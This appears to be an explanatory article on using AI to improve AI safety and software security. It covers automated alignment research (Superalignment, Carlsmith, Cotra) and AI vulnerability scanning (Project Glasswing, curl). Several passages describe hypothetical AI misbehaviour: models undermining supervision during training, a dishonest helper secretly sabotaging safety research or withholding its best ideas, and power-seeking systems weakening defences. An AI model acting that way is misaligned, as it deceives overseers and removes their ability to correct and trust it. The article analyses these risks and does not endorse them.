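# Using advanced AI to produce safety and security solutions, and how competitive pressure affects that

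## What does it mean to use AI against the risks that AI creates?

Using AI against the risks of AI means using capable AI systems to make software, or AI itself, less dangerous. An AI system can search a hospital's booking software for flaws so that engineers can fix them before a criminal finds them. It can also run experiments on how to stop other AI systems from deceiving their users. This was speculation for most of the idea's history, but companies now use AI for both tasks. One motive, given in the developer Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is that AI is beginning to take over the work of building AI, and safety research needs automation too if it is to keep pace.

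### Misbehaviour and misuse

An AI system can do harm because it misbehaves, or because it works well and somebody uses it to attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, covers the two separately, as malfunctions and malicious use.

Alignment aims to prevent misbehaviour by making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An assistant asked to clear a crowded inbox, for example, could empty it by answering the emails or by deleting them. An aligned assistant does whichever the person meant. Failures of this general kind occur in practice. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that the company's Claude models took during evaluations and internal use.

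Misuse does not require that kind of failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's detailed account of how attackers used one of its models for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. A model that does exactly what a thief asks is aligned with the thief's intentions. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they note that the intentions in question may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Making a model more obedient therefore does not prevent misuse, and keeping criminals from using it does not ensure that it acts as intended.

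The terms "safety" and "security" follow the same division. Safety here means that an AI system does not cause serious harm through its own behaviour. Security means protecting software, networks and AI systems against people or AI agents who attack them. Usage varies a good deal. Bengio and colleagues, for example, also count harm from misuse under safety, and keep "security" for an AI system's resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. The two also overlap in practice, because a misbehaving AI system may itself break into a computer, and good security helps against that too.

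### Repair and research

Two remedies have real evidence behind them. One is repairing software, and the other is alignment research.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, an online shop's order form might accept an order for minus two shirts and credit the customer with the price. The vulnerability is the missing check on the quantity. If the shop and the maker of its software do not yet know about the flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as ordering the negative shirts and withdrawing the credit before anyone looks at the accounts. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here perhaps a single line of code that rejects any quantity below one.

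*Understanding Patches*, a help page from Louisiana State University, compares a software patch to the fabric that repairs a hole in clothing. But while a tailor mends a single coat, a software patch has to be installed on every copy of the program after its maker publishes it. Attackers may keep targeting a vulnerability for months or even years after the update is available, according to *What are patches?*, a guide from CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency.

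AI can help secure software by finding suspicious passages in the code, writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, and drafting the patch. But an attacker would take the first two steps in much the same way as a defender, and then use the flaw instead of reporting it to the software's maker.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A researcher might notice that a model flatters its users, devise and run a new kind of training, and measure whether the model flatters less and has kept its other abilities. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports such experiments with little human help. AI companies already use AI for related work. Casper and colleagues observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that the human operators may struggle to understand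 and verify the oversight.

Better code and alignment research don't address every AI risk. Better code won't help a clerk who loses a job to automation, or stop someone who has used a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon. Alignment research partly addresses the weapons risk, by making models reliably follow their developers' rules about what to refuse.

### The systems that do the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago may be unremarkable today. Frontier models can find flaws and run experiments that weaker models cannot, which makes them valuable to both defenders and attackers.

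An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. A developer can refuse users access to a closed model or withdraw it, but once the weights are released, people can run the model themselves and change it as they like. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them where nobody is monitoring, but they also see large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources.

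An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent could log in to a railway's website, compare the later trains, change a booking and enter the new time in a calendar, whereas a chatbot that isn't an agent might only explain how to change the ticket.

As of late 2026, AI agents can run an alignment experiment from literature search to trained model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers on failures that public tests can measure. In security, Casper and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Developers still have to repair the vulnerabilities that are found.

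### Where the idea came from

The idea of using AI to control AI is much older than today's systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso contains both the proposal and its difficulty, because people would need a docile machine before they could safely ask it how to keep machines docile.

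Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, tried to find a way round this. Drexler assumed a hard case with four conditions:

1. AI systems can build better AI systems, which build better ones still, rapidly and without a clear limit.
2. Nobody can see what these systems contain or how they work.
3. Constant pressure to apply AI ensures that people will use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) widely.
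4. No full solution to the dangers of superintelligent agents is ready.

The third condition involves competition. Drexler listed the momentum of competitive research and development, profits, and gains to health and knowledge as pressures to use the technology, and concluded that it would be unwise to plan on nobody using it. He thought people should look for low-risk ways to use it instead. Interim safety measures might provide more time and allow experiments. They might also let people apply superintelligent problem-solving to managing superintelligence, which Drexler called perhaps crucial.

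Drexler's method starts with a system that can improve AI systems by whatever measure its operators choose. Drexler suggested that they choose compactness rather than intelligence, and ask for the system with the shortest description that can still learn as well as the original (the "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length). A human infant shows why this might be useful, since it knows no words but can learn any language. Vocabulary takes up space and is easy to teach later, so a system under pressure to be small would drop it. It would also tend to drop any plan for acting on the outside world, because such a plan needs many particular facts about that world.

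The remaining system would be a powerful learner with almost no knowledge. People would then train copies of it in one narrow subject each, such as proving theorems or designing circuits, while controlling what information went in. They could return each copy to a fixed starting state after every task, so that it didn't accumulate other knowledge, and link several specialists together for larger jobs. Safety would come from limiting the system's knowledge, so nobody would have to interpret its internal workings.

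Drexler acknowledged that the techniques could not ensure safety by themselves and identified several gaps. The scheme assumes that AI will become able to improve AI before it develops dangerous agency, or that developers can restart from a version saved before the danger arose. Specialized systems that are safe individually might be unsafe in combination, and designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on one continuum.

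Developers have since taken a different approach from the one in the report. They train frontier models on very large and varied data, and they build agents that use tools and act on the web, which is nearly the opposite of a specialist that knows one subject. The report's condition about competitive pressure remains more relevant than its engineering proposals.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turned the general idea into a research programme eight years later. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team with four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. They argued that existing alignment methods relied largely on people judging a model's output, and that people will not be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. The team would therefore build an automated alignment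 researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, adds that the plan depends on the automated researcher being trustworthy.

Leike and Sutskever relied on training and testing, whereas Drexler hoped to make a system safe by limiting what it knew. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems' output on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Automated searches would look for problematic behaviour and for problematic structures inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst of them. Leike and Sutskever conceded in a footnote to the announcement that some assumptions might fail, including the assumption that models would be unable to detect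 and undermine supervision during training.

OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had ever specified whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end.

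These people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who led the company, replied that it had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models then under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

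The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, but it closed long before anyone could tell whether its plan would work. The episode therefore shows little about the plan's merits, though it offers some evidence about how a safety programme fares when it has to compete for resources inside a company with products to launch. Work on similar ideas has continued since. Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic, and Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 announcement as a forerunner of their own agents.

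### Three questions

Evidence is needed to tell whether the remedies work. A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the program, then reach the people who run it. An alignment method has to work outside the tests used to develop it, and someone has to be able to tell whether it does.

Even an effective remedy may come too late if others use the same AI systems to attack first. Militaries, intelligence agencies, criminals and rival states all have reasons to want these systems. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged it uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

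Haste could make the outcome better or worse. An AI race is a contest in which being first is worth so much that developers or states accept more risk to go faster. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. Haste might also help if it gives defenders strong tools sooner. But the chips that run safety experiments can also train and run the next product, and according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's safety team kept losing the argument over how to use them in 2024.

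## Why might the plan work, and what must be true for it to work?

Like Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks safety research needs AI's help to keep pace with AI development. His essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) explains how that could work and what could prevent it.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help people build more capable ones, which help build the next. In the safety loop, people use the AI systems they can already run safely to get better at handling more capable ones. They can then use the next generation safely, and it can do more safety work.

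A company can use the same model in two feedback loops, one that improves capabilities and one that improves safety. Suppose the model writes excellent code. One team uses it to redesign the training process, so the next model is more capable. Another team uses it to write tests that catch a model lying to its users. If the tests work, the company can rely on the next model a little more and use it to write better tests.

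Carlsmith's idea of safety work includes making AI safe, judging how dangerous the next step would be, and slowing down when necessary. AI could therefore help people keep safety ahead of capabilities or hold capabilities back. The drawback of holding capabilities back is that safety researchers then have to work without more capable AI to help them.

Safety work can become much faster and still fall behind. Imagine a company that starts the year with 20 unsolved safety problems, each adding the same amount of risk. At human speed, its capabilities research creates 10 new problems a year and its safety researchers can solve 8, so it ends the year with 22. Then AI makes the safety work ten times faster. What happens next depends on how much AI has sped up the capabilities research:

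| Speed of safety work | Speed of capabilities research | New problems in the year | Problems researchers can solve in the year | Unsolved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 10× | 5× | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| 10× | 10× | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 10× | 20× | 200 | 80 | 140 |

In the bottom row, the researchers solve ten times as many problems as before, but the company still ends the year with seven times its original risk. If safety work speeds up by a factor *s* and capabilities research by a factor *c*, the backlog shrinks only when 8*s* is greater than 10*c*. If safety work runs at ten times its old speed, capabilities research must stay below eight times its own old speed for the backlog to shrink.

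The example is much simpler than real research. One severe problem could matter more than a hundred small ones, and one good idea could solve many problems. The example also covers only one company. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a similar complaint about the framework in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He said that each developer has its own level of capability and its own ability to handle that capability, and that everyone's survival depends on all of the developers. Carlsmith replied that he had covered this in an earlier essay and had kept the framework simple on purpose. Still, a careful company could clear its own backlog of problems while a careless rival's backlog kept growing.

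### The sweet spot

The plan needs models that could radically improve safety work but could not overpower humanity given the precautions in place. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". Better precautions widen the range by making more capable models safe to use. For instance, AI could help secure the computers that a misbehaving model would need to break into.

Carlsmith sketches a five-step strategy. Developers reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get the best safety work out of the models, and do a lot of that work. The fifth step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

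Staying in the sweet spot means slowing capabilities research. Developers who slow down too early spend the extra time with models that can't help much, while those who wait too long are working with models that could overpower them. Carlsmith is wary of concluding from this that developers should save any slowdown for the sweet spot. Early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier by giving people practice and setting up institutions. People also have good reason to doubt developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment.

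If development continues past the sweet spot, people will be relying on AI systems to choose not to disempower them, even though the systems could. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone". Containment is no longer enough at that point, so alignment must already have worked.

The plan depends on a range of capability in which models are useful for safety work but not yet dangerous. Models might become dangerous first, or developers might pass through this range too quickly to use it. Some evidence suggests the range exists, since the successful alignment experiments that Chen and colleagues reported did not require a model able to overpower its overseers. It is not yet known whether the research needed to align superintelligence would require one.

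### Four conditions

For the plan to work, four things have to be true:

1. AI labour is cheap, and people can copy it.
2. People can often check a solution more easily than they can find one.
3. Developers actually direct the labour at safety.
4. There is enough time to use it.

AI labour could be cheap because, as Miles Brundage points out in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, training an AI system costs much more than running it. A developer that has just finished training a new model can therefore run a huge number of copies of older models and use them to look for signs of danger in the new one. But a dangerous model is also cheap to copy once somebody has trained it, and cheap AI labour doesn't remove physical delays. Brundage notes that AI-designed vaccines won't stop a very contagious outbreak if nobody can distribute them fast enough.

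Checking is easiest when a test can settle the matter. If an exploit works, the vulnerability is real, however hard it was to find. Alignment research is more mixed. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes work that can be tested by experiment or formal proof from conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. For example, an experiment can show whether a training method reduces how much a model flatters its users, but none can show in advance that a superintelligent system will stay honest once it no longer needs its developers.

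Carlsmith would automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. If one way of questioning the model reliably led them to the right answers, that would be some reason to use it where nobody knows the answer. The evidence would be weaker for alignment research than for physics, because experts agree less about what good conceptual work in alignment looks like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the AI agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

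Ajeya Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail on the third condition. Cotra used to fund technical safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, which evaluates AI capabilities. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe, but that none had said what share of their AI labour would go to safety. Cotra imagined a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and only 100 of them working on safety. Those 100 might outnumber the company's human safety staff but would make up 0.1% of its AI labour.

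A binding commitment would be hard to design. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies could agree to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra thought such a contract might break antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and inspectors with enough technical knowledge to apply it. Cotra would rather see companies raise the share steadily as models improve, since large organizations find it hard to change course suddenly. A number alone doesn't guarantee much either, since OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power and didn't keep that promise.

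### How long the window might last

The fourth condition is enough time. Cotra's window opens when AI can do nearly all of the research that improves AI, and closes when superintelligence is beyond human control. The 80,000 Hours episode summary gives Cotra's estimate of its length as "perhaps a year or less". Cotra also thinks that the plan needs a window of at least six months to a year without an extraordinary slowdown, and that people have to notice when it opens. The estimate leaves almost no margin, and nobody could respond in time if the window lasted only days or weeks.

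These figures are one informed person's judgement, and nobody has observed such a transition from start to finish. Competition could shorten the window further, because a company that slowed down alone might let a rival catch up.

The order in which AI systems gain abilities matters as much as the length of the window. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a scenario in which AI systems are brilliant at improving AI but bad at everything else. People would know that the window had opened, but the systems couldn't give them useful help. Cotra considered this less of a problem for experimental safety research, which resembles the work of building AI, than for negotiation, policy or moral philosophy. One remedy would be to get the systems to improve themselves at the neglected tasks first.

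Outside organizations might also be unable to get help when they need it. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model to itself. Even if it sold access, it might want so much computing power for its own research that a charity or university couldn't afford the price. Close competition could help safety work by keeping the leading models on sale. Cotra guessed that it would do so at the start of the window, but was much less certain about what would follow.

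Cotra does not think people should accept the default pace. Given a clear warning, Cotra would stretch the year into ten or twenty, preferably through slow progress rather than a complete stop followed by a jump. Developers could do this partly by moving AI labour from capabilities to defence. They could then choose how much to slow down, and the models would still be doing useful work.

### Other proposed uses

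Small differences in timing could matter outside alignment too. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that speeding up a protective tool by a few months could be enough to have it ready before the danger it addresses. For example, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA is more useful if it is running before AI can help somebody design a dangerous virus. People can often speed up such a tool on their own, by collecting training data or building a good performance test, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement.

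Their list of protective tools includes AI that forecasts technological change, checks facts, and helps people with hard moral questions. AI negotiators could look for agreements that rival countries or companies would accept, and AI inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets. Other systems could monitor for weapons development without invading people's privacy, strengthen information security, or detect new pathogens. Brundage adds AI advisers that might help leaders avoid groupthink, and simulations where leaders could test decisions.

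The evidence for these uses is uneven. Besides software repair and alignment research, Brundage reports that companies already use AI at large scale to give feedback during training and to watch for misuse. OpenAI's investigators have also used ChatGPT to sort and translate material from disinformation campaigns. Forecasts are easy to score because they can eventually be compared with what happened. Brundage calls the AI mediators, advisers and simulators "quite speculative". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI treaty inspectors, but the idea is untested. They also warn that better coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power.

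### Can people rely on a helper they don't trust?

Critics doubt that people can hand over to AI the work that is supposed to make AI trustworthy. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares this to a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink, and doesn't know enough to see that the order makes no sense. In alignment, Wentworth writes, "we would then be The Client, and probably a very ignorant one".

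Even if the AI is honest, people who know little about alignment may ask it the wrong question, misunderstand a good answer, or accept a bad one. Developers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, but this doesn't work when they can't tell that anything is wrong. Wentworth advises people who hope to hand alignment research to AI to become better at alignment themselves.

A reviewer commenting below Wentworth's essay replies that people can understand many ideas they could not have invented. If they couldn't, somebody who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that ignorant clients get nothing from experts, and it applies especially well to research with clear experimental results. But the reviewer accepts that a reckless company might follow its AI's reckless advice, and thinks the approach needs small steps and strong safeguards.

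A dishonest AI helper would be worse, because it could do good work on capabilities while secretly sabotaging the safety research or withholding its best ideas. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the danger extends to other protective work, because an AI system that wanted power would have reason to weaken defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Carlsmith replies that the first systems able to do expert research may not be plotting against anyone, particularly if they resemble current models and work on short, limited tasks. If they are plotting, other tests might reveal it. Failing that, developers could restrict a suspect system to research whose results they can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until researchers found a way to rule out such plotting.

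Opinions differ on how much to worry about current models. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job believing that current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If the optimists are right about current models, the plan can at least start with trustworthy models, but it would still need a way to check that their successors were as reliable.

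### Is a strong enough helper already too dangerous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that alignment would have to be solved before the plan could begin, because an AI able to align superintelligence would itself be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about the people involved. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

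Carlsmith replies that the helper doesn't have to be superintelligent. Like the automated researcher OpenAI planned in 2023, it could work at about the level of human experts and help align stronger systems one generation at a time. Aligning such a helper should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence.

This answers the circularity objection, but the process could still fail. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of making the next one trustworthy, and nobody catches the failures. The chance that all ten steps succeed is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. Independent checks at each step would improve the odds, which is a reason to keep people and older models involved.

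The dispute is over whether the hard part of alignment can be divided into pieces that expert-level systems can do and others can check. If it requires an insight beyond any human expert, adding more copies of these systems may not help. Carlsmith accepts that possibility, and says that people would then have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of Yudkowsky's institute favoured human enhancement as of early 2024. Enhancement would probably require a long worldwide pause, which Carlsmith thinks is too unlikely to count on. AI's success with measurable failures in 2026 weakens the claim that AI can't contribute to alignment before it becomes dangerous, but doesn't settle whether AI can solve the whole problem.

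### Does faster safety work speed up everything else?

A method that makes an AI agent better at safety experiments will often make it better at other experiments too. In the example of the 20 problems, a tool that doubled the speed of both kinds of research would make the backlog grow twice as fast.

Carlsmith replies that people can wait until AI labour becomes available and then make sure safety gets plenty of it. They can also focus on tools that do little for capabilities. Finally, he argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that any extra progress caused by safety work is probably small compared with the benefits of that work.

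The reply about spending is more convincing for a small charity than for a leading AI company. The charity adds little to a huge industry, but the company's safety researchers may develop a general method for managing AI agents that their colleagues can apply to the next product the same week. The outcome then depends on how the company divides its computing power and staff.

Some commercial work also helps safety, because companies need reliable ways to evaluate AI-generated work and will pay to develop them. But a mistake in evaluating commercial work may lead only to a failed training run, while a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith acknowledges that companies could use the plan as cover for developing dangerous capabilities, but argues that the plan's merits should be judged separately from that abuse.

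## Can AI find and repair flaws in software?

By late 2026, AI systems were finding thousands of real software flaws, some in code that experts had searched for decades. They were less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was and often failed to repair complicated ones.

### How a scan works

An AI security scan usually starts by mapping the program. The system reads the files, works out what each part does, and notes where data arrives from outside, because an attacker could get in at those points. In an online shop's software, for example, the order form would need closer inspection than the page of opening hours. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes a tool that helps Claude map a program in this way and then start many copies of itself to search different parts at once.

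Older tools look for known patterns of bad code, or feed a program millions of random inputs and wait for it to crash. A language model can also check whether code does what it is meant to do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data transfer program curl, observes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools notice when code doesn't do what a comment describes, or when it breaks the rules of an internet protocol. They can therefore catch flaws that random inputs miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it.

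Suspicious code may be harmless, so the system next tries to trigger the suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program. If the copy crashes or reveals data it should protect, reviewers have something concrete to check. The system also rates the flaw's severity as low, medium, high or critical, based on how much damage an attacker could do with it. "Serious" here means high or critical.

Finally, the system drafts a patch. On the product page for its commercial scanner, *Claude Security*, Anthropic promises that no patch is applied without the customer's approval. According to SecurityWeek, the scanner now runs on Mythos 5, a restricted model, and customers receive the findings but not access to the model.

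### From a competition to Project Glasswing

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams entered their systems in the final in August 2025. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for real flaws.

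When flaws are planted, the judges have a list of what there is to find. No such list exists for real software, so people have to check every finding, and nobody knows how many flaws a scan has missed.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a staged-access program that gave selected defenders a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public could use it. Anthropic wanted the defenders to secure important software before attackers had similarly capable models. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. The US National Security Agency has also used Mythos. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150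 more members in over 15 countries, including organizations in power, water and healthcare.

Within a month or so, Anthropic and its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported several individual results:

- Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.
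- Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.
- In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

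Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results. Anthropic holds back the details of a flaw until users have had time to install a patch, because publishing them earlier would help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier was not satisfied with this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

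For flaws it finds in open-source software, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic didn't change the finding after publishing the fingerprint, but not that the finding was correct.

### How many of the findings are real?

The open-source work provides better evidence, because outside reviewers have checked some of it. By 22 May, Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 findings, and had rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings rated serious. They judged 1,587 of these (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than Mythos had rated them.

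Anthropic projected from these rates that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. That figure is 62.4% of 6,202, and it assumes that the unchecked findings are as accurate as the checked ones.

By 2 November the share of findings that reviewers judged real had risen to 94.2%, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). This figure covers findings of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable with the one from May. It also covers only 6,376 of 37,966 findings, or about 17%. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German review of the data, that the rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining findings are real.

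A finding can also count as real without being useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers, who look after an open-source project and decide which changes go in, might leave a flaw alone because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws.

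Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts the rate for another reason. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than repaired flaws in Anthropic's records. This is weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one. But duplicates were a real problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that it had counted many flaws more than once.

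Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have some reason to play down its flaws. Garrity suspects Claude was rating severity from a generic prompt, without expert guidance. Whatever the cause, a maintainer who receives ten reports with nine marked serious still has to work out which to fix first.

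Some organizations check AI findings before passing them on. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This checking takes the human time that the scan was supposed to save.

### What happened with curl

Anthropic offered curl access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, but the access never came. Someone else eventually ran Mythos on curl and sent the report to Stenberg, curl's maintainer. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and gave it the lowest severity rating.

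Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws better than earlier AI tools, and concluded that the excitement over it was "primarily marketing". Those earlier tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The Mythos report also described about 20 ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms, and Stenberg still considers AI tools far better than traditional ones at finding security flaws. Stenberg warns that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

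SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry instead attributed the result to curl's strong security. Curl is an unusually hard target, but later discoveries show that it still had many flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there during the scan. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced an early release to fix 22 more, including one "rather significant" flaw. A single scan can therefore miss many flaws, even with a very capable model.

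Anthropic scanned curl again in November through a free service called OSS Scanner. Projects that join agree to receive reports that no human has reviewed, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains. This scan produced many more findings:

| Curl team's verdict | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| **Total reported as vulnerabilities** | **5** | **45** |

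Of the 45 November reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of the problems were vulnerabilities. One report proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but said they called problems vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which reduced the number that qualified. Because the flaws were so minor, Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme.

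### A better model or a bigger search?

Mythos might have found so many flaws because it was better than earlier models, or because people suddenly spent much more on looking for them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and developing exploits as separate skills.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

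The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in free model use, and a search that large might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, but recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one if someone has already pointed the model to the right part of the code.

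Test scores don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, on which models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But according to Epoch AI, CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, and the model has to make the program crash. A high score shows that a model can confirm a flaw it has been told about, which is useful for checking reports, but not that it can discover one.

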